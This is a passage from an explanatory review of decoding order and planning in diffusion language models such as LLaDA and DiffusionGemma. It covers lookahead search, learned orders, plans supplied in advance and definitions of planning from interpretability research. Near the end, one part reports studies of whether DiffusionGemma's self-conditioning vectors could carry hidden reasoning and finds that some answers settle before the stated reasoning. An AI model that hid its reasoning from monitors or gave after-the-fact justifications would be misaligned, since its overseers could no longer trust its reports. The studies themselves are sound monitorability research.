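Other results suggest that freedom of order can help in training. LLaDOU, a version of LLaDA with an extra component trained to choose positions, reportedly scores 59.1% on HumanEval, compared with 49.4% for JustGRPO, though the two are almost level on GSM8K and their training differed in other ways. Jeon and colleagues took three reinforcement learning methods, including that of Ni and colleagues, and improved all three by replacing the left-to-right answers with answers from their own entropy-guided method.

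### Looking ahead over orders

Choosing the order creates a lookahead problem that left-to-right generation doesn't have, because the choice of which position to fill next affects what the model can see when it fills the others. Confidence-based decoding doesn't account for this effect and fills whichever position the model is currently most confident about.

Mo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Large Language Diffusion Models with Foreseeing Movement*, try out several candidates before committing one. They score each candidate token by

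Score = log p(token now) + Σ expected log p(token later), summed over the positions still unfilled

The first term is the ordinary confidence. To compute the second, the program provisionally fills in the candidate, runs the network again, and takes the negative of the remaining predictions' total entropy, which measures how certain they have become.

Suppose that in the marble problem a comma has a probability of 95% and would leave a total entropy of 3.0, while "20" has a probability of 80% and would leave 0.6 (these numbers are invented). The comma scores log 0.95 − 3.0 = −3.05, and "20" scores log 0.80 − 0.6 = −0.82. Confidence-based decoding would commit the comma, but this method commits "20" because it leaves less uncertainty about the rest of the sentence.

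The table shows LLaDA's accuracy in percent. ARC is a set of science questions. The accelerated version searches only when the model's confidence is low and otherwise commits several high-confidence tokens at once.

| Test | Best of three confidence rules | Search over four candidates | Accelerated version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 81.20 | 82.34 | 81.96 |
| HumanEval | 43.29 | 45.73 | 44.51 |
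| Countdown | 19.14 | 25.00 | 21.48 |
| ARC | 82.55 | 86.68 | 86.30 |

The gain is four problems on HumanEval and about one percentage point on GSM8K. The full search is also slow because each candidate needs its own run of the network. On GSM8K, it cut LLaDA's speed from 11.5 to 4.6 tokens per second, while the accelerated version reached 42.7. Widening the search improved results up to a point, then made them worse. Mo and colleagues attribute the decline to errors in the model's predictions, which a wider search relies on more heavily.

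These comparisons show that lookahead improves on confidence-based decoding, but they don't test it against left-to-right order. The score also favours choices that leave little uncertainty, and Ni and colleagues blame this preference for the loss of variety. A decoder of this kind may work well when one answer is enough but explore alternatives poorly. The entropy-guided method of Jeon and colleagues starts with the most uncertain position instead.

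### Learning where to write

Asano, Kozuno and colleagues (2026), in *Where-to-Unmask*, asked how much a diffusion model could gain from a better order if its predictions stayed the same. They used an oracle, a decoder that has access to the correct solution. For each unfilled position, it calculates

Score = p(correct token) − highest p(any other token)

and picks the position with the highest score. The model still supplies the token, always the one it finds most likely. Asano and colleagues then trained a second network to imitate the oracle's order without seeing the solution. The table shows accuracy in percent for a LLaDA model that they had fine-tuned on each task. StrategyQA consists of yes/no questions that require combining several facts.

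| Order | GSM8K | MATH | StrategyQA | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 20.0 | 13.5 | 41.5 | 0 |
| Left to right | 50.5 | 21.5 | 63.5 | 0 |
| Largest gap between top two tokens first | 60.5 | 18.0 | 65.5 | 11.0 |
| Learned | 70.5 | 28.5 | 68.5 | 8.5 |
| Oracle | 84.5 | 41.5 | 84.0 | 99.5 |

The oracle's scores overstate what a good order could achieve, because the oracle also uses the answer key. On a yes/no question where the right answer is "yes", it can leave the answer blank while the model assigns "no" a higher probability, then fill it in once "yes" becomes more likely. A decoder without the answer key can't use the right answer to decide when to fill in the blank.

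The learned order is a fairer test, and it beat left-to-right order on all four tasks. But the baseline on GSM8K was low. Asano and colleagues let the model choose among all 256 positions, and even the learned order scored only 70.5%, compared with 78.6% for LLaDA when Ni and colleagues decoded in blocks of 32. The fine-tuning and scoring differed too, so this doesn't show that blocks are better than a learned order, but the gain might be smaller in a stronger setup. The method also needs training problems with known solutions and a second network of LLaDA's size running during the first half of decoding.

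Order matters most at the start, when few tokens have been filled in and the model's predictions are least accurate. When Asano and colleagues replaced the oracle's order in one tenth of the passes, accuracy usually fell furthest if those passes came early. Using the oracle for about the first half of the passes was enough to keep nearly all of its advantage. Similarly, Mo and colleagues found on GSM8K that their lookahead score agreed with ordinary confidence on only about half of the early choices, but on more than 90% of the late ones.

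The value of a free order also depends on the task. Left-to-right generation solved none of the Sudoku puzzles here, but it suits most mathematical solutions and programs. Ni and colleagues limit their claim to such tasks, so their results don't rule out an advantage for free order on other tasks.

### Plans written in advance

If a diffusion model can't work out its own plan early enough, another model could supply one. In *Think First, Diffuse Fast*, the independent researcher Earl St Sauver had Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much more capable next-token model, write a plan of about 100 tokens for each problem. St Sauver added each plan to LLaDA's prompt, so every position in the output could attend to it from the first pass. The table compares LLaDA with Llama 3.1 8B, a next-token model of the same size that received the same plans. Figures are percentages.

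| Test | LLaDA alone | LLaDA with plan | Llama alone | Llama with plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 75.6 | 87.2 | 82.0 | 87.7 |
| HumanEval | 37.2 | 50.0 | 45.7 | 47.0 |
| MATH-500 | 35.8 | 41.8 | 43.0 | 49.6 |
| Countdown | 19.1 | 31.2 | 19.1 | 31.2 |

St Sauver argues that a diffusion model has to coordinate distant positions before any of them contains text, and that a plan helps it do so. LLaDA gained more from a plan than Llama did on GSM8K and HumanEval, and on the first pass it gave the plan 1.8 times the attention expected from its length. But the two models gained about equally on the other tests, which doesn't fit a weakness specific to diffusion.

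LLaDA also had more room than Llama to improve on GSM8K. To allow for this, St Sauver tested a compressed version of Llama that scored 73.2% without a plan. A plan raised its score by 7.1 points, compared with 11.6 for LLaDA, although the compression garbled about 5% of its answers. LLaDA's score without a plan was low partly because it filled two tokens per pass. Filling one at a time raised that score to 79.3%.

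Much of the benefit probably comes from the planner's ability. Plans by Llama 3.1 8B lowered LLaDA's GSM8K score to 74.0%, and LLaDA's own plans left it at 74.9%, statistically indistinguishable from having no plan. Plans with a wrong strategy reduced the score to 59.3%, so LLaDA clearly follows the plans it receives. The planner rarely just stated the answer. In a run with shorter outputs, plans raised accuracy from 69.0% to 82.0%, and LLaDA still scored 80.1% on the 1,022 problems whose plans didn't contain the answer.

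LLaDA seems to need both a plan's strategy and its numbers. In the same test, it scored 86.9% with the original plans and 74.5% with plans whose numbers had been altered, which was 1.1 points below its score with no plan. Altering the numbers therefore removed the entire gain. St Sauver instead concludes that LLaDA uses the strategy but not the numbers, because the altered plans scored only slightly below having no plan.

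A diffusion model can also learn to write its own plan. In *Planned Diffusion*, Israel, Jin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Dream to begin each response with a short outline, written from left to right. The outline gives each part a topic of up to three words and an approximate length. The program then creates that many unfilled positions for each part, and the model fills all the parts in parallel. The plan sets roughly where everything goes, which an ordinary diffusion model has to predict.

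AlpacaEval is a set of 805 instructions where another language model judges which response is better. On this test, planned diffusion was 1.27 times as fast as a next-token version of the same model and had a win rate of 49.2% against it, where 50% would be a tie. A variant in which the parts can't attend to one another while the model fills them was 1.81 times as fast, but its win rate was only 44.6%. In a test with less training, removing the topics halved the win rate, from 46.7% to 23.3%.

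The plan's main benefit here was speed. Ordinary diffusion without a plan, filling one position at a time in order of confidence, had the highest win rate (52.6%) but took 25 times as long as the next-token version.

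## What counts as planning when a model sees every output position at once?

An outline that a model writes before its answer is a plan in the everyday sense. Without an outline, it is harder to say whether a model plans. The most precise definitions come from research on next-token models, and they require a later word to be already active at an earlier position. That condition doesn't carry over to a diffusion model, which processes every position on each pass and may fill the last one first.

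### A definition for next-token models

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, turned the carrot couplet into a general test. They ask whether a model that is predicting one token, y_n, is already planning a later token, y_m. They examine sparse autoencoder features, each at a particular layer and token position t, and set two conditions:

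- Future-token encoding: the feature's direction promotes y_m. When they convert the direction into token scores, y_m is among the K highest.
- Precursor influence: if they subtract a multiple of that direction at position t and regenerate everything after t, then y_n changes, at least one token between y_n and y_m changes, and y_m disappears from the output.

The model is planning if a single feature meets both conditions, with t < n < m. If a feature promotes y_m but has an effect only immediately before y_m appears, the model is improvising.

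Claude 3.5 Haiku's couplet shows why the definition needs three positions. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit" at the newline, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" became "His hunger was a powerful habit". The first three words stayed the same, so testing "His" would show no influence. The line changed from the fourth word on, where "a" replaced "like", and it no longer ended in "rabbit". The test therefore detects a plan with t at the newline, n at "like" and m at "rabbit".

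Nainani and colleagues draw no conclusion about planning in two cases. If y_m already appears in the prompt, the model may only be attending to it there. If subtracting the direction produces nonsense, the intervention may have damaged the model instead of removing a plan.

Testing every feature at every position of a 100-token prompt would take about 42 million tests in Gemma 2 2B (the paper gives 4.2 million, which is too low by a factor of ten). The method therefore starts with the smallest set of features that recovers at least 60% of the model's prediction of y_n, usually 20,000 to 30,000 combinations of feature, layer and position. It keeps the features that promote a later token, groups those that promote the same token, and subtracts all the features in each group at once.

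The instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B completed the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No features met both conditions, and the features that promoted "habit" mattered only at the final step. This agrees with Jacopin's findings in the same model family. Of 60 MBPP programming problems that the model could solve, Nainani and colleagues classed 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and left the other 36 unclassified.

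In one planning case, the model wrote code to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which requires the expression x[1] near the end of the line. A feature promoting "1" was active before the comma that precedes this expression. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead and never wrote "1".

Another case from Nainani and colleagues shows a weakness in the test. In a task that uses the tetrahedral number formula n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6, they trace a plan for the "2" back to the word "find" in the prompt. But "find" comes before the prompt mentions tetrahedral numbers, and causal attention prevents the model from using later tokens at that position. The hidden state there would be the same for any prompt that began "Write a function to find", so it can't contain a plan for this formula. A direction can pass both conditions because the later output depends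 on it, even if the model hasn't chosen the later token yet. They also report features that pass even though only one of their ten promoted tokens appears later and the rest look unrelated to the task.

Hanna and Ameisen define backward planning more strictly, requiring the words in between to suit the planned word. Nainani and colleagues accept any change in those words, so an intervention that disrupts the whole line could meet their condition without showing that the original words led up to a planned word. Hanna and Ameisen also distinguish planning from merely representing a later word. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a representation of Austin at "Texas" might cause the final word, but it probably plays no part in producing "is", which would follow whatever the capital was.

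### Three claims inside one word

Sion divides claims about planning differently, into claims about content, processing and guidance. Content means that hidden states contain information about possible later events. Processing means that the model constructs or updates this information. Guidance means that the information affects what the model chooses. Evidence for one doesn't establish the others. The test by Nainani and colleagues addresses content and guidance, but doesn't show how the model arrived at the later token.

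Even a claim about content has to meet five requirements in Sion's framework:

- a clearly defined future target;
- a measurement before the output, at a stated place in the model;
- a signal that changes when the researcher changes the alternative in question;
- controls that rule out reconstructing the target from the prompt, the choice or the list of candidates;
- a probe that demonstrably works, with enough data to detect an effect.

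A target can easily fail the fourth requirement, as happened in Sion's experiment. He first planned to probe for the final state of the path the model didn't choose. In all 300 pilot worlds, this was the state with the lowest reward printed in the prompt, so a program could find it by comparing numbers without following any path. He replaced the target before recording any hidden states. His experiments tested only content, and he doesn't claim they validate the framework.

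He also warns that something can happen before the output but after the model has settled on an answer, and that the layers of a network aren't moments in time. Both warnings matter more for diffusion models, which repeat all their layers on every pass and may predict the same word for many passes before the program commits it.

### When position is no longer a clock

A next-token model writes tokens in order of position. A diffusion model can fill positions in any order, so let s_i be the pass on which the program fills position i. Nobody seems to have applied the planning criteria to a diffusion model, so the table is an analysis of what would happen, not experimental results.

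| Condition for next-token models | On a canvas |
|---|---|
| The later token is not in the input | Fails once the program commits the later word early |
| A hidden state encodes the later token | Easy to meet at that token's own position, since training asks for a prediction there |
| That state is at an earlier position | Says nothing about time, because attention runs in both directions |
| Regenerate everything after position t | Has no clear meaning, so the researcher must restart from a particular pass |
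| The next token and those in between change | "Next" and "in between" must refer to decoding order, and several tokens can come next at once |

One way to repair the definition is to replace positions with passes. A model would be planning a word for position m on pass s if a hidden state on that pass encodes the word, and if altering the state both prevents the word from appearing and changes a token at some other position n, where

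s ≤ s_n < s_m

The state itself could be anywhere on the canvas or in the prompt. In a next-token model, this reduces to roughly the original definition.

The repaired definition still excludes a rhyme word that the program commits first. No other word of the line is committed before it, and afterwards the rhyme word is part of the input. Nainani and colleagues do not say whether such cases count as planning. A model that writes its ending first therefore never counts as planning that ending, although a person who did the same probably would.

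Sion's controls need a similar change, because a predictor that sees only the prompt and the words to the left is too weak a baseline for a diffusion model. If "starving" is already on the canvas, anyone can guess that an animal might follow, so the baseline has to see every token the model can see on the same pass.

### What diffusion researchers mean by planning

Diffusion researchers use "planning" to mean at least three different things. One is choosing which position to fill. Svete and Sabharwal divide an idealised diffusion model into a planner, which picks the positions, and a predictor, which supplies the tokens. *Planner Aware Path Learning in Diffusion Language Models Training* uses "planner" the same way. It proves that because standard training assumes a random order, the training bound doesn't accurately describe a model that chooses its positions non-randomly. It then adjusts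 the loss to match the planner. A rule that always fills the position where the model is most confident is a planner in this sense, even though it looks no further ahead than the current pass.

Planning can also mean fixing a goal before working out how to reach it. In *Plan-and-Patch* (2026), a plan consists of a goal and an ordered hierarchy of subgoals and steps, where each step specifies an action and the expected observation. A diffusion model writes the plan in blocks from left to right. To repair the plan, the program masks selected parts, and the model fills them in again using the rest of the plan as context. Anyone can read this kind of plan without probing the model.

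In the third meaning, which is closest to the rhyme studies, a representation of later content shapes what the model writes now. *DiffuCoder* (2025) seems to mean something like this when it says that refining the whole sequence in parallel "allows for global planning of content". But a model may not plan this way even if parallel refinement allows it. Even the latent-token experiments of He and colleagues didn't test whether a particular later word shapes an earlier one.

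A model can plan in one of these senses but not in another. The diffusion model that Trainin and colleagues trained on star graphs chose a helpful generation order and worked backwards from a given goal, but it evidently hadn't computed the middle of the path in advance.

### What lasts from one pass to the next

In a next-token model, the hidden state at the newline never changes, so every word of Haiku's second line can attend to the same features for "rabbit". This is why a single intervention at the newline can affect a word several positions later.

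LLaDA begins each pass with only the prompt and the canvas:

next canvas = F(prompt, current canvas, random draws)

If two runs reach the same canvas, each possible continuation has the same probability in both, whatever the network predicted earlier. If LLaDA predicts "rabbit" on one pass and the program doesn't write it to the canvas, that prediction is lost unless the network makes it again. It often will, because most of the canvas hasn't changed.

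Deleting a next-token model's cache and rebuilding it from the text would give the same states, but in LLaDA each new token can change the states at every position, including those in the prompt. Once "rabbit" is on the canvas, the state at the newline before it may reflect the word. Finding "rabbit" at the newline would then be no evidence that the model had prepared it there.

A patch to LLaDA lasts for one pass and has no later effect unless it changes a token that the program commits. To imitate the next-token experiments, where a patch to a cached state lasts for the rest of the text, a researcher would have to repeat the patch on every pass.

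DiffusionGemma's self-conditioning is an exception. As Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, what it passes on for each position is an average of token vectors, weighted by the model's prediction. If the prediction is 60% "rabbit" and 40% "habit", the network receives

0.6 · e(rabbit) + 0.4 · e(habit)

where e is a token's vector, so both candidates can persist.

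To test whether this channel could hide reasoning, Engels and colleagues estimated the longest chain of computation that DiffusionGemma can perform without passing through a readable state. The upper bound was 28.6 times that of the matching Gemma 4 model if the vectors are unreadable, and 1.1 times if they are readable. They then restricted the vectors to the eight most likely tokens at each position, or to tokens with a probability above 3%, with little loss in benchmark scores. In 800 user conversations, the likelier tokens were mostly the final token at that position or a nearby one, or a word of similar meaning. So the vectors seem to carry mainly human-readable predictions of the final text.

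The Alignment Forum post *does diffusiongemma do latent reasoning* goes further and reports that the single most likely token is largely enough if the program samples more gently and over more passes. Gao also found, on two prompts, that the model almost never replaced a token after accepting it. So an accepted token in DiffusionGemma may in practice be nearly as final as a committed one in LLaDA.

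DiffusionGemma also processes the prompt once and keeps the cache fixed while it fills the canvas. If the prompt contains the first line of a couplet and the newline after it, the model's state at that newline stays fixed, as in an ordinary Gemma model. The patch that Ma and Rui used on Gemma-3-27B should therefore work on DiffusionGemma without being reapplied at each step.

Models that put vectors on the canvas instead of tokens are another exception. *Continuous diffusion language models* (2026) describes systems such as Diffusion-LM, which represent words as vectors and add noise to them. A partly formed word can then remain on the canvas and become clearer over successive passes.

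### A word without a position

The features for "rabbit" in Haiku did not have to specify that it would be the seventh word. A next-token model can prepare a word and leave its position open until the line is about to end. A diffusion model with a fixed canvas has to output a separate probability for "rabbit" at each position, which leads to the positional uncertainty that Kim and colleagues describe.

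Engels and colleagues found traces of this in DiffusionGemma. Some of the likely tokens at a position didn't end up there but did appear up to ten positions away in the final text. The researchers interpret these tokens as candidate words that the model hasn't yet assigned to a position.

However, only the output layer has to tie a word to a position. A diffusion model's hidden states could hold "rabbit" at the end of the first line, then move it to whichever slot ends up last. Guo and colleagues found something similar with factual recall: LLaDA retrieved the answer at the subject's position and moved it to the gap late in the pass. A vague prediction for the last slot is therefore weak evidence that the model hasn't selected a rhyme.

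### The couplet on a canvas

Suppose the prompt contains "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the canvas has seven slots for the second line, one per word. A diffusion model could produce "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" in three ways. The canvases and probabilities are invented.

| How the rhyme arises | Canvas partway through | What we can see | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
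| Committed first | □ □ □ □ □ □ rabbit | The rhyme word itself | Whether the other words will depend on it |
| Predicted and used | His □ □ □ □ □ □ | A forecast for the last slot, such as 60% "rabbit" | Whether that forecast affects the other slots |
| Settled when reached | His □ □ □ □ □ □ | A vague forecast, or a clear one that no other slot uses | Whether the sound of "grab it" is active elsewhere |

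All three cases produce the same finished line. The last two rows also have the same canvas, and the forecast can't reliably separate them because even a clear forecast may have no influence. Distinguishing the three cases requires interventions. Nobody seems to have published such a test for rhyme in a diffusion model, so the next table contains only predictions.

| Intervention | Committed first | Predicted and used | Settled when reached |
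|---|---|---|---|
| Block attention to the last slot while it is unfilled | Rest of the line still fits the rhyme | Earlier words fit the rhyme less well | No change |
| Block attention to the last slot after it is filled | Other words fit the rhyme less well | No change, as the line is complete | No change, as the line is complete |
| Patch in the last slot's state from a couplet with another rhyme | A different word goes in first, and the rest follows it | Other words change before the last slot is filled | At most the last word changes |
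| Force left-to-right order | The method becomes impossible | Little change | No change |
| Move the end of the line by one slot | The rhyme word goes into the new last slot | The forecast moves to the new last slot | No change until the end is near, apart from effects of length |

Blocking attention to a slot can harm the output whatever the slot holds, so blocking a different unfilled slot would serve as a control. The model can also use the last slot to determine how long the line is, so blocking it could change the output even if the slot holds no forecast. If blocking has no effect, the model may be getting the rhyme directly from "grab it", as most next-token models seem to do.

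The patch has to be applied at the right layers. If information about the rhyme reaches the unfilled slot as late in the forward pass as factual information does, patching an early layer would transfer nothing, and patching one of the last layers might be too late to affect other positions. The result might be negative even if the model relies on the rhyme at some other position.

Forcing the model to generate from left to right tests whether it needs to write the ending first. If the lines still rhyme and the earlier words still lead up to the rhyme, it doesn't. Moving the end of the line tests whether the model's choice of final word is tied to one slot. If it predicted "rabbit" in slot seven and now predicts "rabbit" in slot eight, the choice doesn't depend on the exact position. If the predicted word changes, the result is harder to interpret, since a longer line may suit a different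 ending.

A researcher could score any of these tests using Maar and colleagues' method of removing the last word and the first line and checking whether the remaining words still lead to the rhyme.

The closest published results come from DiffusionGemma. In a poetry example from the Alignment Forum post, the Jacobian lens, which estimates the words a hidden state promotes on average, reveals the rhyme one line in advance in both Gemma 4 and DiffusionGemma. The rhyme is therefore decodable, but the post describes no intervention on it.

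A simpler experiment in the same post does intervene on a forecast. DiffusionGemma had to pick a letter, then write the letter three places later in the alphabet. It normally chose G and J. Partway through, the researchers raised the probability of H in the first slot but left G as the most likely letter. One pass later, the second slot switched from J to K. So an unsettled prediction can change what the model predicts elsewhere, even if it isn't the most likely one for its slot.

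That mechanism meets the requirement in the "predicted and used" row, although here the influence ran from left to right and the task was easy. There was no significant effect when the task was to multiply the letter's place in the alphabet. A rhyme version would raise "habit" in the last slot and check whether "starving" changes to a word such as "powerful".

### Is it planning if the goal is already on the canvas?

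Suppose the model does fill in "rabbit" first and the other six words fit it. On one view, this is a clear case of planning, because the model fixes an ending and then finds words that lead to it. Replacing "rabbit" with "habit" on the canvas would probably change the words before it, just as suppressing the feature did in Haiku. People often plan on paper, and it would be odd to say that a poet stops planning when she writes down her rhyme.

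On the other view, the network is only conditioning on visible text. With "rabbit" in place, it estimates the probability of each missing word given the visible words. It would do the same if a user had supplied "rabbit", and in plain masked diffusion its input doesn't show whether the word came from the user or the model. BERT also fills gaps to suit the words after them, and few people would call that planning. *Think First, Diffuse Fast* similarly describes the plans it puts in LLaDA's prompt as "just" additional context.

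The two views are partly about different systems. In a single pass, the network conditions on whatever input it is given. The network and the decoding program together also selected the ending, so it makes more sense to ask whether the combination plans. Even then, writing the ending first isn't enough to count as planning. The Alignment Forum post found that on easier problems, DiffusionGemma's answer tended to settle before the reasoning supposedly behind it, and replacing part of that reasoning with random tokens was less likely to change the answer. When the answer came first in this way, the reasoning was closer to a justification than a plan.

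A model could fill in a rhyme word first for an equally shallow reason. Few words rhyme with "grab it", so the last slot may be the easiest to fill, whether or not six sensible words can lead up to "rabbit". One could test this with a first line whose ending has two common rhymes and a second line too short to end sensibly in one of them. A model that takes the rest of the line into account should choose the unsuitable rhyme less often than it does when the second line is long enough for both, while a model that only fills the easiest slot should choose it about equally often at either length.
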